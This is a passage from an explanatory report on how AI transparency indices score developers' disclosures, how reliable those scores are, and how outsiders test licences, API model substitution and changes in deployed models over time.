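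Thirteen of the 38 losses came in two steps, from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and from the first Falcon models to Falcon 2. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, before the first Stanford index, and then ranked first in that index with it. A series that starts in October 2023 therefore misses one of the largest losses in the sample. DeepSeek declined more recently and more steadily, losing one point at each of its last three steps, ending with V4-Flash in 2026.

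### How equal or rising totals hide losses

OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but only 14 of those points were for the same disclosures. OLMo 3 gained points on web crawling, the subject matter of the data, and the hardware. It lost points on the amount of computing power, who provided it, and whether the model derives from an earlier one. The OLMo 3 documents are therefore more useful for studying the data, but in some respects less useful for estimating the energy used in training.

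The Llama family went down and then partly back up. These are the questions on which at least one of the three releases earned a point:

| Question | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Meta acquired the data | Yes | No | No |
| Main public datasets | Yes | No | No |
| Whether it used data from its own products | No | Yes | No |
| Data processing (three questions) | Yes, all three | No | Yes, all three |
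| Mix of languages | No | Yes | No |
| Duration of training | Yes | No | No |
| Type and number of chips | Yes | No | Yes |
| Provider of computing power | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data size, training stages and objectives (three questions) | Yes, all three | Yes, all three | Yes, all three |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Meta's score rose by two points from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. It gained three points for describing how it processed the data and one for hardware, but lost the two points it had earned for disclosing the mix of languages and for saying whether it used data from its own products.

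Meta never went back to listing the sources of its training data. For Llama 1, it named seven sources and gave each one's share, including 67% from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 4.5% from Wikipedia and 4.5% from books. For Llama 3.1, it gave only broad categories, with half the data described as general knowledge and a quarter as mathematics and reasoning. The Llama 3.1 report describes how the data was filtered in detail, but an author trying to find out whether Meta used a collection of books would learn more from the Llama 1 report.

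Some of these losses result from a strict scoring rule. Meta gave a precise and useful figure for Llama 3.1's base training, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but got no point because it didn't explain how it had measured or estimated the figure. It also missed the point for overlap between training data and test questions, because it reported the overlap for several important tests but not for all of them.

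A few sentences can also change a score by several points. Phi-3 gained four points for questions about customers' data and licensed data, and Phi-4 lost the same four. Since a plain denial can earn these points, a short statement that appeared in one report and not in the next might explain all eight changes.

### What the comparison can't settle

The most important limit of Islam and Zaman's study is that they scored documents as they stood in 2026, rather than when each model was released. Developers of a 2023 model had had three years to add a dataset page or release some code, while those of a model from the summer of 2026 had had weeks. This probably raises older models' scores and exaggerates the decline in openness. It would matter less for families such as Llama, whose scores rest mainly on technical reports.

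The rule about earlier documents can also lower a newer release's score. If a developer used the same filtering as before but didn't say so, the newer release lost the points. The rule is defensible because readers of the newer report can't tell whether the filtering changed, but the lost points may reflect a missing sentence rather than a decision to conceal anything.

The choice of models has the opposite effect. Islam and Zaman normally required a technical report, which is probably why the Llama sequence stops before Llama 4. They also covered only models that outsiders can download, excluding Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's closed models. Several comparisons also aren't between a model and its direct successor. The last Phi release is a small multimodal model, and the last DeepSeek release is V4-Flash, one variant of its generation.

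Scores also depend on where the evidence comes from. In the 2024 Stanford index, Mistral 7B earned 15 of the 32 upstream points. Islam and Zaman gave the same family of models one point out of 24. They used different questions from Stanford's, and also different sources. Mistral filled in a report for Stanford, in which it could earn points for stating that it employed no outside data workers, while Islam and Zaman relied on what Mistral had published with the model.

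### OpenAI's documents and the wider population of models

The best long-term comparison for closed models covers a single company. In *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models*, Xu and Mustafaraj (2024) followed OpenAI's model reports and usage policies from the first GPT in 2018 to GPT-4. They adapted a method from the social study of technology in which researchers write a kind of biography of a product through its successive versions.

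According to Islam and Zaman, OpenAI became clearer about its models' limitations and uses but more opaque about how it developed them. That fits both the GPT-4 report and OpenAI's 2025 scores, which were much better for safeguards than for data and computing power. A single total would combine these opposing trends and show little change, as OpenAI's total did between the first two Stanford editions.

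Most models come from developers other than OpenAI and Meta. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, many of them adapted from someone else's base model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced which of 1.86 million models on the site derive from which, and found that derived models have less documentation than their parents. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as that of a model derived from it, and about 30% of the derived models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated.

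A short card can be adequate, since someone who has adapted Llama for customer service doesn't need to repeat Meta's account of base training if the card links to it. The new information should be about the adaptation, and a generated card may contain little of that. This trend also differs from the one in the Stanford index because it runs from original models to their adaptations, not from year to year.

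By contrast, Laufer and colleagues found that when a derived model's licence differs from its parent's, it tends to be more permissive. Models derived from those under Google's Gemma licence, which restricts some uses, most often carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which contain no such restrictions. An index based only on licences would count this as growing openness. In some cases, whoever adapted the model may have had no right to relax the terms, as with the research-only Baize data in Falcon.

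Two separate studies of Hugging Face provide only weak evidence of a trend across the whole site. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reported that 21,902 models, or about 40%, had documentation. Laufer and colleagues put the share with a model card at 67% in 2025. But the two teams may not have counted the same things as documentation, and a rise in automatically generated cards would increase the second figure while adding little information. Half of the cards in the later study had fewer than about 240 words.

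Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2026), in *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use*, avoided that problem by observing models on Hugging Face over time. After more than a year, they still found limited documentation of training datasets, possible biases and licences. Only a small share of models, from a few families, had terms of use that forbade illegal or unethical uses. Their results suggest that openness has stagnated more than declined, at least among ordinary models whose makers never disclosed much.

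### Making the years comparable

The simplest remedy is to keep a fixed core of questions and publish a separate score for it. The Stanford team kept nine questions word for word in 2025, which is too few for a useful score. A core of about 30 would leave 70 questions free to change. It could cover topics that will matter for as long as developers train models, such as data size, the main sources of data, computing power, energy and test methods. The team could report the core score for all companies, and separately for those that appear in every edition.

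A second remedy is to score the same companies under both the old and the new rules in the year when the rules change. The difference would show how much of any change in scores comes from the new questions. Doing this with even four or five companies would have helped in 2025. Rescoring the published 2024 reports by the 2025 rules would take less work but be unfair to the companies, which hadn't yet been asked the new questions.

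Rescoring older models works better for audits that rely on public documents, as Islam and Zaman's study shows. Auditors need dated copies of the documents, so that a 2023 model gets credit only for what its developer had published by a chosen point, such as three months after release. The Internet Archive has copies of many of these documents.

An index should publish the points gained and lost beside each total, whatever its rules. OLMo 3's entry would read "17, no change (3 gained, 3 lost)", with the six questions listed underneath. The Stanford team already publishes every company's answers, so it could do this for its unchanged questions without collecting anything new. As it did in 2024, the team should also mark which points rest on facts that a company supplied only for the index. Otherwise, a company that stops writing a report could appear to have withdrawn information.

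Developers could remove much of the remaining doubt themselves. Islam and Zaman recommend that each release come with a short record of which earlier descriptions still apply, which have changed, and where to find the evidence. If Meta had stated whether Llama 2's data came from the same seven sources as Llama 1's, nobody would have to guess whether the list had changed or Meta had just stopped publishing it.

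## How reliable are the scores?

The Stanford scores are reliable enough to separate companies that are far apart, such as IBM and Meta, but not companies only two or three points apart, such as Google and Amazon. Two people who read the same evidence usually give it the same mark. The bigger uncertainty is whether they have all the evidence, and that depends a good deal on how much the company helps them.

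### From a document to a mark

The simplest mistake an auditor can make is to miss a document. For the 2023 edition, the Stanford team found all its evidence by searching the web. Bommasani and colleagues later asked companies to write reports instead, citing the risk of missing something as one reason. In a footnote, they also asked whether a company counts as transparent about information that is online but that a careful, systematic search doesn't find.

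Even the right document may not contain a direct answer. A scorer then has to decide whether a passage about something similar is close enough, and the rules don't always help. Under the 2024 Radboud rules, a model card is marked open if it is comprehensive and partial if it gives partial insight, but there is no set number of missing facts that separates the two. Scorers also differ in how generous they are. The Stanford index covers whether a company discloses its five largest data sources. Wan and colleagues say they were lenient about how companies ranked those sources, which is sensible, but another team might have been stricter.

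Language is a further problem in scoring the two Chinese companies in the 2025 index, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A Chinese-speaking team member did an extra round of searching for both, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they may still have missed information that is hard to find with English searches on Google. Some of the questions may also fit American companies better. One is about how a company coordinates with government bodies after release, which a Chinese company may do through channels that the question doesn't cover.

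A zero means that the auditors found no disclosure, or found one that didn't meet the rule. The company may still do the thing in question. Anthropic, for example, got no point for its bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, because it hadn't disclosed some key terms. Similarly, xAI scored 14 because the Stanford team found adequate disclosures on 14 questions, and readers can infer little from that score about what xAI does on the other 86. Islam and Zaman give the same warning about their own scores.

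### How often two scorers agree

In every Stanford edition, two team members scored each indicator separately, then compared their scores. How often they agreed is the best available evidence of how clear the scoring rules are.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Disagreements | 148 | 206 | 138 |
| Agreement | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 53% | 51% | 52% |
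| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The last two rows are estimates. Raw agreement is flattering when there are only two possible marks, because two people who never opened the documents would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For 2025, suppose each scorer awarded a point about 41% of the time, which was the final average score. If they did so at random, both would award the point in 0.41 × 0.41 = 17% of cases, and both would withhold it in 0.59 × 0.59 = 35%. Chance agreement is about 52%, so kappa is (0.894 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.78. Researchers often treat anything above 0.6 as substantial agreement, though that cut-off is only a convention.

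The 41% is an assumption, because Wan and colleagues don't report how often each scorer awarded a point. The true rate was probably lower, since the scorers did this work before the companies replied, and many scores then went up. The difference doesn't matter much, because kappa would still be about 0.75 at a rate of 31%.

Bommasani and colleagues expected scoring to become less subjective in 2024, when companies started answering each question directly, but agreement between scorers hardly changed. It rose in 2025, after the team had rewritten the rules and given companies an example of a good answer for each indicator. IBM copied the format of the examples in almost all its answers. The timing suggests that vague rules had caused more of the disagreement than scattered evidence had.

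But the 2025 judgements may also have been easier. Amazon, Anthropic and Google together answered 90 of their 300 questions by saying in some form that they don't publish the information. Such answers take little training to score, and kappa doesn't correct for easy questions. If 30% of all the judgements were this easy, the scorers would have disagreed on about 15% of the rest, which is close to the overall rate in earlier years.

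The 138 disagreements average between ten and eleven disputed points per company, which the two scorers settled by discussion. As a rough guide to the noise, if each settlement were no better than a coin toss, a company's total would usually land within about three points of its average over many repeats. Noise of that size could easily explain Google's two-point lead over Amazon, but not Writer's 23-point deficit to IBM. The noise would be larger if the more generous scorer tended to win the arguments for one company and lose them for another.

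Both scorers belonged to the team that wrote the rules. They may share assumptions that an outsider wouldn't, so the agreement figures don't show whether a different team would give the same scores.

### What happens when companies reply

After the first round of scoring in 2025, the team sent the companies their draft scores. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to 66. A few of the changes came from the team making its own scoring more consistent.

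The average change of 9.71 probably covers only the seven companies that wrote their own reports, because whole-number changes can average 9.71 across seven companies (68 ÷ 7) but not across 13. Those seven would then have averaged about 44 before they replied and 54 afterwards. The other six companies ended up with an average of 25, so the reply stage accounts for up to a third of the gap between the two groups.

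These exchanges with companies both correct errors and reward effort. Companies know their own documents better than anyone, and a scorer who overlooked a page or misread a sentence ought to change the mark. Clarifications also become public in the final report, so readers learn more. But a company that can spare staff for long email exchanges and video calls will gain points that an equally open but busier company won't. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in.

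The corrections also mostly raise scores, because companies have good reason to dispute a zero but not a point they didn't deserve. IBM, for instance, had no reason to question the generous point it got for saying that Granite isn't derived from another model. Draft scores were probably too high in some places and too low in others, and this process corrects more of the low ones.

Wan and colleagues tried to check how much of the gap in scores comes from taking part. They picked six indicators that a company can meet only by publishing something the team could have found unaided, such as the model's weights or its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six on these, and the others averaged 3.5. So the companies that didn't write reports do seem to be somewhat less open, regardless of the effort they put into the index. But I wouldn't rely much on this comparison, because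 every company passed two of the six indicators and the difference comes from only the other four.

Of the six companies that didn't write reports, only Anthropic and DeepSeek discussed their draft scores with the team. The other four, Alibaba, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, have the lowest scores in the index. Those scores are best read as minimums, because the team may well have missed some of the companies' disclosures but is unlikely to have credited them with any they didn't make. Publishing each company's draft score beside its final one would show readers how much the companies' replies changed the scores.

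### An AI agent as a searcher

The team also tested whether software could find evidence that people miss. It built an AI agent, a program that uses a language model (here, Anthropic's Claude 4) to carry out a task in several steps. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten searches of the company's own websites and pages and read the PDFs it found. The team ran it on the six companies that hadn't written reports and compared its findings with those of the human researchers.

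These are the average numbers of indicators per company on which one side found more than the other:

| Indicators | People found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (34) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model (30) | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream (36) | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All 100 | 8 | 13 |

The agent did better overall for five of the six companies and tied with the researchers on Alibaba, where each found more on 16 indicators. It did best on downstream questions, about use and policies, where the answers are spread over many web pages. It was weaker on questions about how a company built its model. Wan and colleagues think this is because that information is deep in a few long documents that somebody has to read and understand.

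The researchers' mistakes were nearly all omissions. The agent also left things out, and it returned false positives, passages that looked relevant but weren't. Identifying these often took an expert. The team therefore used the agent only to gather evidence, and people decided every published score.

The agent searched for evidence using a model from Anthropic, one of the scored companies, but there is no sign that this affected the results. It found more than the researchers did on 13 indicators for Anthropic, the same as its average across the scored companies.

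The result casts more doubt on the older scores. If experienced researchers overlook useful evidence on 13 indicators per company, the 2023 edition, which relied entirely on people searching, must have had similar gaps. Not all of the missed evidence would have earned a point, but some probably would have.

### Language models that propose the marks

Auditors have since let a language model draft the scores as well. Islam and Zaman had ChatGPT propose a score for each of their 984 judgements (41 releases on 24 questions), and then each researcher in turn checked every score.

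This is thorough, but it gives no measure of how often independent scorers would agree, because nobody scored a release without first seeing somebody else's answer. Islam and Zaman acknowledge this and accept that the earlier decisions could have influenced the second reviewer. People readily accept a plausible answer with a tidy justification, so if ChatGPT overlooked a sentence on page 60 of a report, a reviewer checking its evidence might not look for it. Their finding that 11 comparisons went down and six went up could hold despite a fair number of such errors, but without an error rate it's hard to tell how many.

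Researchers can still measure agreement when models do the scoring. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, had two models from different companies separately read 40 technical reports and list what each report presented as new. For each novelty, the models then judged whether the report had tested it by comparing results with and without it. They had to support every judgement with a quotation, and a script checked that the quotation appeared in the report. Kappa was 0.67 for how well a report had tested a claim, and between 0.73 and 0.88 for other items, such as whether the report disclosed its computing power.

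That compares well with the Stanford team's figures, but the 0.67 covers only the 51 claims that both models had listed. Another 53 were on only one model's list and went to a third model for a decision. As with the human researchers, finding the evidence was harder than judging it. The two models marked the claims they shared fairly consistently, but only about half of all the claims were on both lists.

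Two models can also agree and both be wrong, and the script can't check whether a model correctly interpreted the passage it quoted. Only a comparison with people's judgments can test for these errors. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to pushy users, included such a comparison, in which three people independently labeled 50 transcripts. It notes that many studies that use models as judges omit this step.

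Audits that use a model to draft marks could do something similar by having two people score a random 100 of the 984 judgements without seeing the draft. This would take a small fraction of the time needed to check them all. If the two people agreed with the final marks 90% of the time, the agreement rate across all 984 would probably lie between 84% and 96%, which is imprecise but much better than having no estimate.

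### The scorers' own interests

The people who score AI companies tend to come from the same small field as the people who work for them. Kevin Klyman, one of the four researchers who contributed equally to the 2025 index, took a job at Google that October. Wan and colleagues disclose this on the first page. They say the team had finalised all the scores before then, Klyman took no further part, and Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Their timeline is too broad to confirm when scoring ended, as it puts the final stage between September and December. Google's score fell by six points from the previous edition, so there's no obvious sign of favour.

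Bommasani, who leads the index, was also one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code as a way of complying with the AI Act. The 2025 index finds that companies that signed scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that didn't. Readers should know that someone who helped write the code was involved in that comparison, but the paper discloses this in a footnote. The conflict-of-interest statement at the end covers only ties to companies.

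According to the paper, the code probably hadn't yet affected how much companies disclosed. The signatories' lead also depends heavily on IBM, shrinking from 11.2 points to about four without it.

The statement covers each of the other researchers. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for running open models, and was a consultant to Microsoft until 2023. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre was an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024. This is more than most papers disclose, and it would be hard to assemble a team with the right expertise and no such history. But the paper doesn't list which two people scored each company, so readers can't check whether anyone scored a former employer.

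### When the printed numbers disagree

The 2025 paper misstates the scores for Anthropic (43 instead of 46) and Meta (28 instead of 31) in places. It also gives two figures for Meta's fall since 2024, 29 points and 23. The correct figure is 29. Meta's fall since 2023 was 23 points, so somebody probably wrote the wrong year.

These slips are easy to spot and do little harm, but others affect the conclusions. In one passage, Wan and colleagues write that the average score of IBM and AI21 Labs is more than three times that of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. The final scores give a ratio of about 2.7.

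A more serious discrepancy affects the comparison between established technology firms and start-ups. The paper reports that the established firms did slightly better, with an average of 46.4 against 35.6. Recalculating from the final scores, using the paper's own lists of companies, gives nearly identical averages of 41.0 for the established firms and 40.4 for the start-ups, and a median of 35 for both. The printed average for established firms is exactly right if xAI counts as a start-up, so the team may have moved xAI to the established group without updating the figures.

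None of these errors affects a company's final score. Readers can find and correct them only because the team published every company's total and its mark on every indicator. If the team had published only the averages and a chart, the advantage of established firms would have looked like a real finding. Journalists and researchers should recalculate any group comparison from the index before citing it, which takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

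### Evidence links and expert review

The Radboud team relies on links to public evidence, and an expert reviews each proposed mark before publication, under the procedure Liesenfeld and Dingemanse set out in 2024. Developers get no special chance to reply in private, so a company with a large policy team has no advantage over a university laboratory.

The links help readers spot marks that are too generous. If the database marks a model's training code as open, a sceptical reader can follow the link and see whether the code is there. The links are much less useful for marks that are too harsh, because when the auditors have found nothing, there's often nothing to link to, and a reader who doubts the mark has to repeat the search. The Stanford team's exchanges with companies are better at exposing harsh marks than generous ones, because companies are keen to point out what the scorers missed.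 An index that used both methods would catch more errors than either method does alone.

Expert review also has limits. It didn't stop the Mistral entry from linking to another company's model card. The team seems to make most of its edits directly, so many marks may not get a separate review. A reviewer who starts from somebody else's proposed mark is in the same position as the second reader of ChatGPT's drafts.

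Liesenfeld and Dingemanse don't report how often their contributors and reviewers agree. This matters more for their index than it would for Stanford's, because each mark changes a model's score more. Moving one of the 14 features in their 2024 framework from partial to open adds about 3.6 percentage points, while a Stanford indicator is worth one. Their three-level scale also has two boundaries where scorers can disagree, instead of one. If two members of the team marked 100 of the current entries' features without seeing the existing marks, they would have a first estimate of how far to trust the ranking.

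## What do public documents leave hidden, and what can outsiders test for themselves?

A document audit records what a developer has said and released, not whether the statements are true. In the Stanford index, a false statement could earn the same point as a true one. Outsiders can check some of these statements by comparing them with the files the developer has released, or by sending questions to the running system and studying its answers.

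### Comparing claims with files

Licences are among the easiest claims to check, because the label and the files are on the same website. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked them on Hugging Face in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, starting with all 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025. Only 7.1% named any training datasets in the machine-readable part of the model card. Some of the others may have described their data in prose, but an automated check of the metadata can't identify the training datasets of most models.

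The team then traced chains that ran from a dataset to a model to a program on GitHub. These contained 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 programs. Licence files were missing from 96.5% of the datasets, 93.4% of the models and 39.8% of the programs.

This matters because even permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and copyright notice. That is hard to do if the original never had them. The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 907 of the programs in the study use, is labelled Apache 2.0 but doesn't include the full licence text.

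The team also searched places such as the readme, in case the licence text was not in a licence file. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, 4.2% included the full text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Large organisations did no better: among the 15 with the most followers, seven of 462 models and datasets had both.

Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing", which makes it sound more deliberate than it probably is. Hugging Face treats a licence mainly as a label on the model card, while GitHub users usually add a file. A developer who chose the Apache label presumably meant to give permission. The researchers, who say they aren't lawyers, warn only that reuse without the text may fall outside the licence. Their figures show that the paperwork is poor, but don't show that most of the labels are false. An index based only on labels will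 make licensing look much better than one based on the licence text.

Falcon's developer offered its models for commercial use, although they were tuned partly on Baize data released for research only. Liesenfeld and colleagues called this a direct violation. That may be too strong, since it isn't clear when a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, and Jewitt and colleagues decline to decide the question. Outsiders could spot the conflict only because they could find out both what data Falcon used and what Baize's terms were. If Falcon's developer had kept its tuning data secret, its licence would have looked cleaner, so checks of this kind mostly catch developers who disclose something.

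### Asking the same questions again

Outsiders can't inspect the files behind an API, and the company can change them without notice. The simplest way to look for changes is to ask a fixed set of questions at intervals and compare the answers.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its best-known test asked each model whether 1,000 numbers were prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to think step by step, but GPT-4 had stopped doing so by June, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

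The drop in GPT-4's score came from a new habit of guessing "not prime" rather than the loss of ability that many readers inferred. The first version of the study made the drop look even worse because it used only prime numbers. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. In a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". In their view, neither version was checking for divisors. The models' abilities come mostly from base training, which companies rarely repeat, while cheaper and more frequent tuning changes how they behave.

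The March version of GPT-4 still scored 84% on the revised test, in which half the numbers weren't prime. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but the choice of numbers may explain it. They left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "prime" unless a number ended that way would get every prime and 67% of the non-primes right, and would score just under 84% overall. The 84% score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes, though this doesn't prove that it relied on the last digit.

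Changes in behaviour can still cause trouble. The June version of GPT-4 more often put extra text around its code, so a customer's software could not run those answers directly. The extra text alone was enough to make an answer fail the test, so the code may have been just as good.

OpenAI had also labelled the two versions by date, so the comparison showed how much two named versions differed, not that one had changed in secret. To detect a secret change, testers have to keep querying the same dated version.

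### Is this the model it claims to be?

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models. They can save money by rounding the weights to fewer digits (quantisation) or by substituting a smaller model. Customers would struggle to notice, because models generate text partly at random, so answers to the same question vary anyway.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical problem. The tester runs the published weights on a trusted computer and collects about ten answers to each of 20–25 prompts, then collects the same number from the API. The next step is to line up pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they match. The distance between the two collections is:

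distance = average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the API answers − 2 × average matches between the two

If both collections come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer at 10. The distance is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6.

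To decide whether 6 is large, the tester draws many pairs of collections from the reference model alone and calculates the distance for each pair. These distances show how far apart two collections can be by chance. The team set the threshold so that a faithful API would exceed it only about once in 100 tests.

In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider), covering four Llama models at nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whether the team ran the weights at full precision or at the commonly accepted 16 bits. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. One was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the paper discloses the connection. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

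A pass is only moderately reassuring. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration 77% of the time, and it was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. A failure doesn't prove cheating, because honest hosts also alter a model's answers through undocumented settings, such as default instructions or penalties for repetition, as *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, since Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between distance and differences in accuracy on coding problems.

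A dishonest host could also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which would barely change the overall pattern of answers. *API-TAIL* tries to detect this by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to produce.

These tests need a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later method that also needs one, typically comparing each API answer with 100 answers from a local copy. Anyone with the hardware can run Llama, but only Anthropic and its partners can run Claude. For a closed model, outsiders can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. Releasing weights therefore lets outsiders check both the developer and every company that resells the model.

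### Watching for changes at low cost

Occasional tests can miss when a change happened, and frequent ones used to be expensive. One project that ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes in a model. A model calculates a probability for each candidate for its next word, and some APIs report the top few in logarithmic form. The team sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first piece of the answer. These vary slightly between requests, so a statistical test is needed to identify a lasting shift. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint for a year costs about 14 cents.

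The researchers followed 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but these also changed more often. By the team's own figures, they changed about 1.1 times per year of tracking, compared with about 0.3 times for the others. Even if a developer's published weights never change, a host can change how it runs them.

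The method can't show what changed. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to the team's questions, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, reported log probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore presents a test that needs only text. The test uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model can make it start with the same word every time. Over 23 days, eight of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different one twice as large.

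A provider that recognised these short, repetitive queries could give them special treatment, though an inconsistency elsewhere might expose the practice. Providers can also make the tests harder without intending to. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though its own API still accepted them.

### How long an audit remains true

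An audit that was correct when it was run can be wrong a few months later if the model has changed. Facchini (2026) measured this in *Auditing a Moving Target* by repeating a bias audit. Language models read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, so any difference in investment came from the founder's apparent gender, origin or education. Each full run took 5,400 requests. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 requests in all.

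**The same model a year later.** Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in 2026 under the same name and through the same service. It offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others in 2025 and about €13,000 more in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain, but no single change passed the strictest statistical test. The requests were identical, character for character, but the 2025 responses included no record of which model had answered, so Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or only how it ran it.

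The second study compared the four original models with their successors. The advantage for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, but each successor had a different overall pattern of bias from its predecessor. This was clearest with DeepSeek. Among founders who received money, the gap between elite and other universities fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an audit of amounts alone would have reported an improvement. But the gap in the chance of being funded at all rose from 7 percentage points to 33. OpenAI's two models ran on the same day, but the other three pairs ran a year apart, so the passage of time may also have contributed to their differences.

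The third study gave each of six models six pitches for different kinds of business, from logistics software to healthcare. The elite advantage held up in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini writes in the abstract that the bias doesn't depend on the industry. That is true of its direction, but for most of the models the bias was roughly two to three times as large for some pitches as for others. The pitches ran in a fixed order, so some of this variation might come from the time of day.

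Facchini concludes that language models as a class share the bias, but that the evidence applies only to one model on one date. The first claim has strong support. The second depends partly on how much a model's results vary from run to run, which Facchini couldn't estimate properly with one repeat per model. Relative to the spread of each model's investments, Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage grew more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's shrank in a year. Either Anthropic's service changed quickly or the measurement is noisier than it looks. GPT-4.1's five-week repeat was steady, so noise is a less likely explanation for its change over the year.

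Three of the four original models could no longer be re-tested in any case, because Google and Mistral had retired theirs and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. An auditor who has downloaded an open-weight model can still test it after a provider withdraws it.

### What providers promise about changes

Facchini also read what six companies say about changing and retiring models, and coded 43 passages from their documentation and contracts as they stood in late October 2026. These are the notice periods for the five that served the models in the first audit or, in Anthropic's case, joined in 2026:

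| Company | Stated notice for standard models | What happened to the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for the November 2024 Mistral Large |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still in service |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek V3.1 withdrawn in May 2026 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

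OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but the company didn't give a reason. No company promised as much as a year's notice, which is how long New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software.

The companies can also easily withdraw these promises, which appear in documentation they can edit. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or notice of changes to a particular model. Anthropic's 60-day promise, for example, is not in its commercial terms. Enterprise customers may have privately negotiated better terms.

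The system behind a fixed version name can still change. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that a dated model will stay the same, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, it brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter, which could have made an audit of the model's refusal rate outdated that day. In October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, which an auditor would have to know to check.

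One person did the coding with help from a language model, so there is no measure of how often a second coder would have agreed. Facchini published the whole table with links, so the individual claims are easy to check.

### Tying evidence to a version

Facchini's main proposal is that every response should include a record of the model the customer requested, the model that produced the response, and a fingerprint of the system that ran that model. Auditors would keep these records with their results, exact prompts, and scoring rules. Readers could later check whether the audit still described the model in use.

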